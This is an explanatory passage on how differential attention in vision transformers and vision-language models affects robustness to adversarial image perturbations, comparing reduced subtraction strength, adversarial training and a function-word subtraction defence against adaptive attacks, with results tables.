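One remedy is to subtract less. When Takahashi and colleagues started λ at 0.5 instead of 0.8 in the single-layer CIFAR-10 network, the attack success rate at 1/255 fell from 84.98% to 40.74%, while clean accuracy fell only from 87.00% to 86.05%. This is good evidence that the strength of the subtraction affects robustness, because the architecture and training data stayed the same.

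The gradient formula does not fully explain the size or shape of the effect. With equally sensitive, opposing maps, lowering λ from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the factor only from 1.8 to 1.5. Starting λ at 0.85 also lowered the success rate, to 75.31%, although the formula predicts a rise. Training changes both λ and the two maps, so the final networks may differ in more than the amount they subtract.

Adversarial training helped too, but at a higher cost:

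| Training of DiffViT | Clean accuracy | Attack success at 0.5/255 | Attack success at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.00% | 63.67% | 84.98% |
| Adversarial, 0.25/255 | 95.18% | 64.34% | 88.24% |
| Adversarial, 0.5/255 | 89.31% | 44.40% | 76.76% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 73.84% | 20.89% | 43.02% |

Training at 1/255 gave about the same protection at that budget as the smaller λ, but clean accuracy was 12 points lower. The rise in clean accuracy to 95.18% in the second row is surprising because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network may not have reached its full accuracy, which would make it a poor baseline.

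The table has no adversarially trained ViT, so it does not show whether differential attention remains a disadvantage after adversarial training. This gap matters because the most robust classifiers all rely on such training, which could make the two maps respond to an attack in the same way. The attack budgets are also small, at most an eighth of the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

### Choosing in advance what to subtract

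Subtracting attention may improve robustness if the designer decides in advance what to remove. In *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) adapted differential attention to models that match pictures with text. Their method computes how function words such as "the" and "of" attend to the image, then subtracts this from the attention of the whole sentence. They reasoned that these words carry little meaning and give an attacker an easy way to link an image to the wrong text.

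They attacked the images with full access to the defence. They also designed an adaptive version that masks the function words while it computes the perturbation, so that the attack doesn't depend on the part the defence removes. These are attack success rates at 4/255 when three models searched the Flickr30k collection for the picture that matches a text:

| Model | AutoAttack, undefended | AutoAttack, defended | Masked attack, undefended | Masked attack, defended |
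|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 16.09% | 13.70% | 80.92% | 75.80% |
| TCL | 81.11% | 58.64% | 81.63% | 86.24% |
| BLIP | 86.39% | 28.37% | 71.27% | 60.64% |

The adaptive attack removed much of the apparent gain. For TCL, a 22-point improvement became a loss of almost 5 points. BLIP kept a substantial gain even when each version was tested with whichever attack was stronger against it (86.39% without the defence, 60.64% with it). The choice of attack matters even for an undefended model, since AutoAttack missed most of the errors that the masked attack found on undefended ALBEF.

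These results show that the effect of subtraction depends on what the model subtracts. They don't contradict Takahashi and colleagues' findings, because the tasks involved matching rather than ordinary image classification and the models did not learn which attention to subtract.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) released a second version of differential attention in January, mainly to make it faster and more stable to train. In *Differential Transformer V2*, the network computes λ from the input, separately for each token and head, and keeps it between 0 and 1. A smaller λ could reduce the sensitivity, but an attacker who changes the input could now change λ as well as the two attention maps. Takahashi and colleagues tested only the earlier version, in which λ is the same for every image once training ends.
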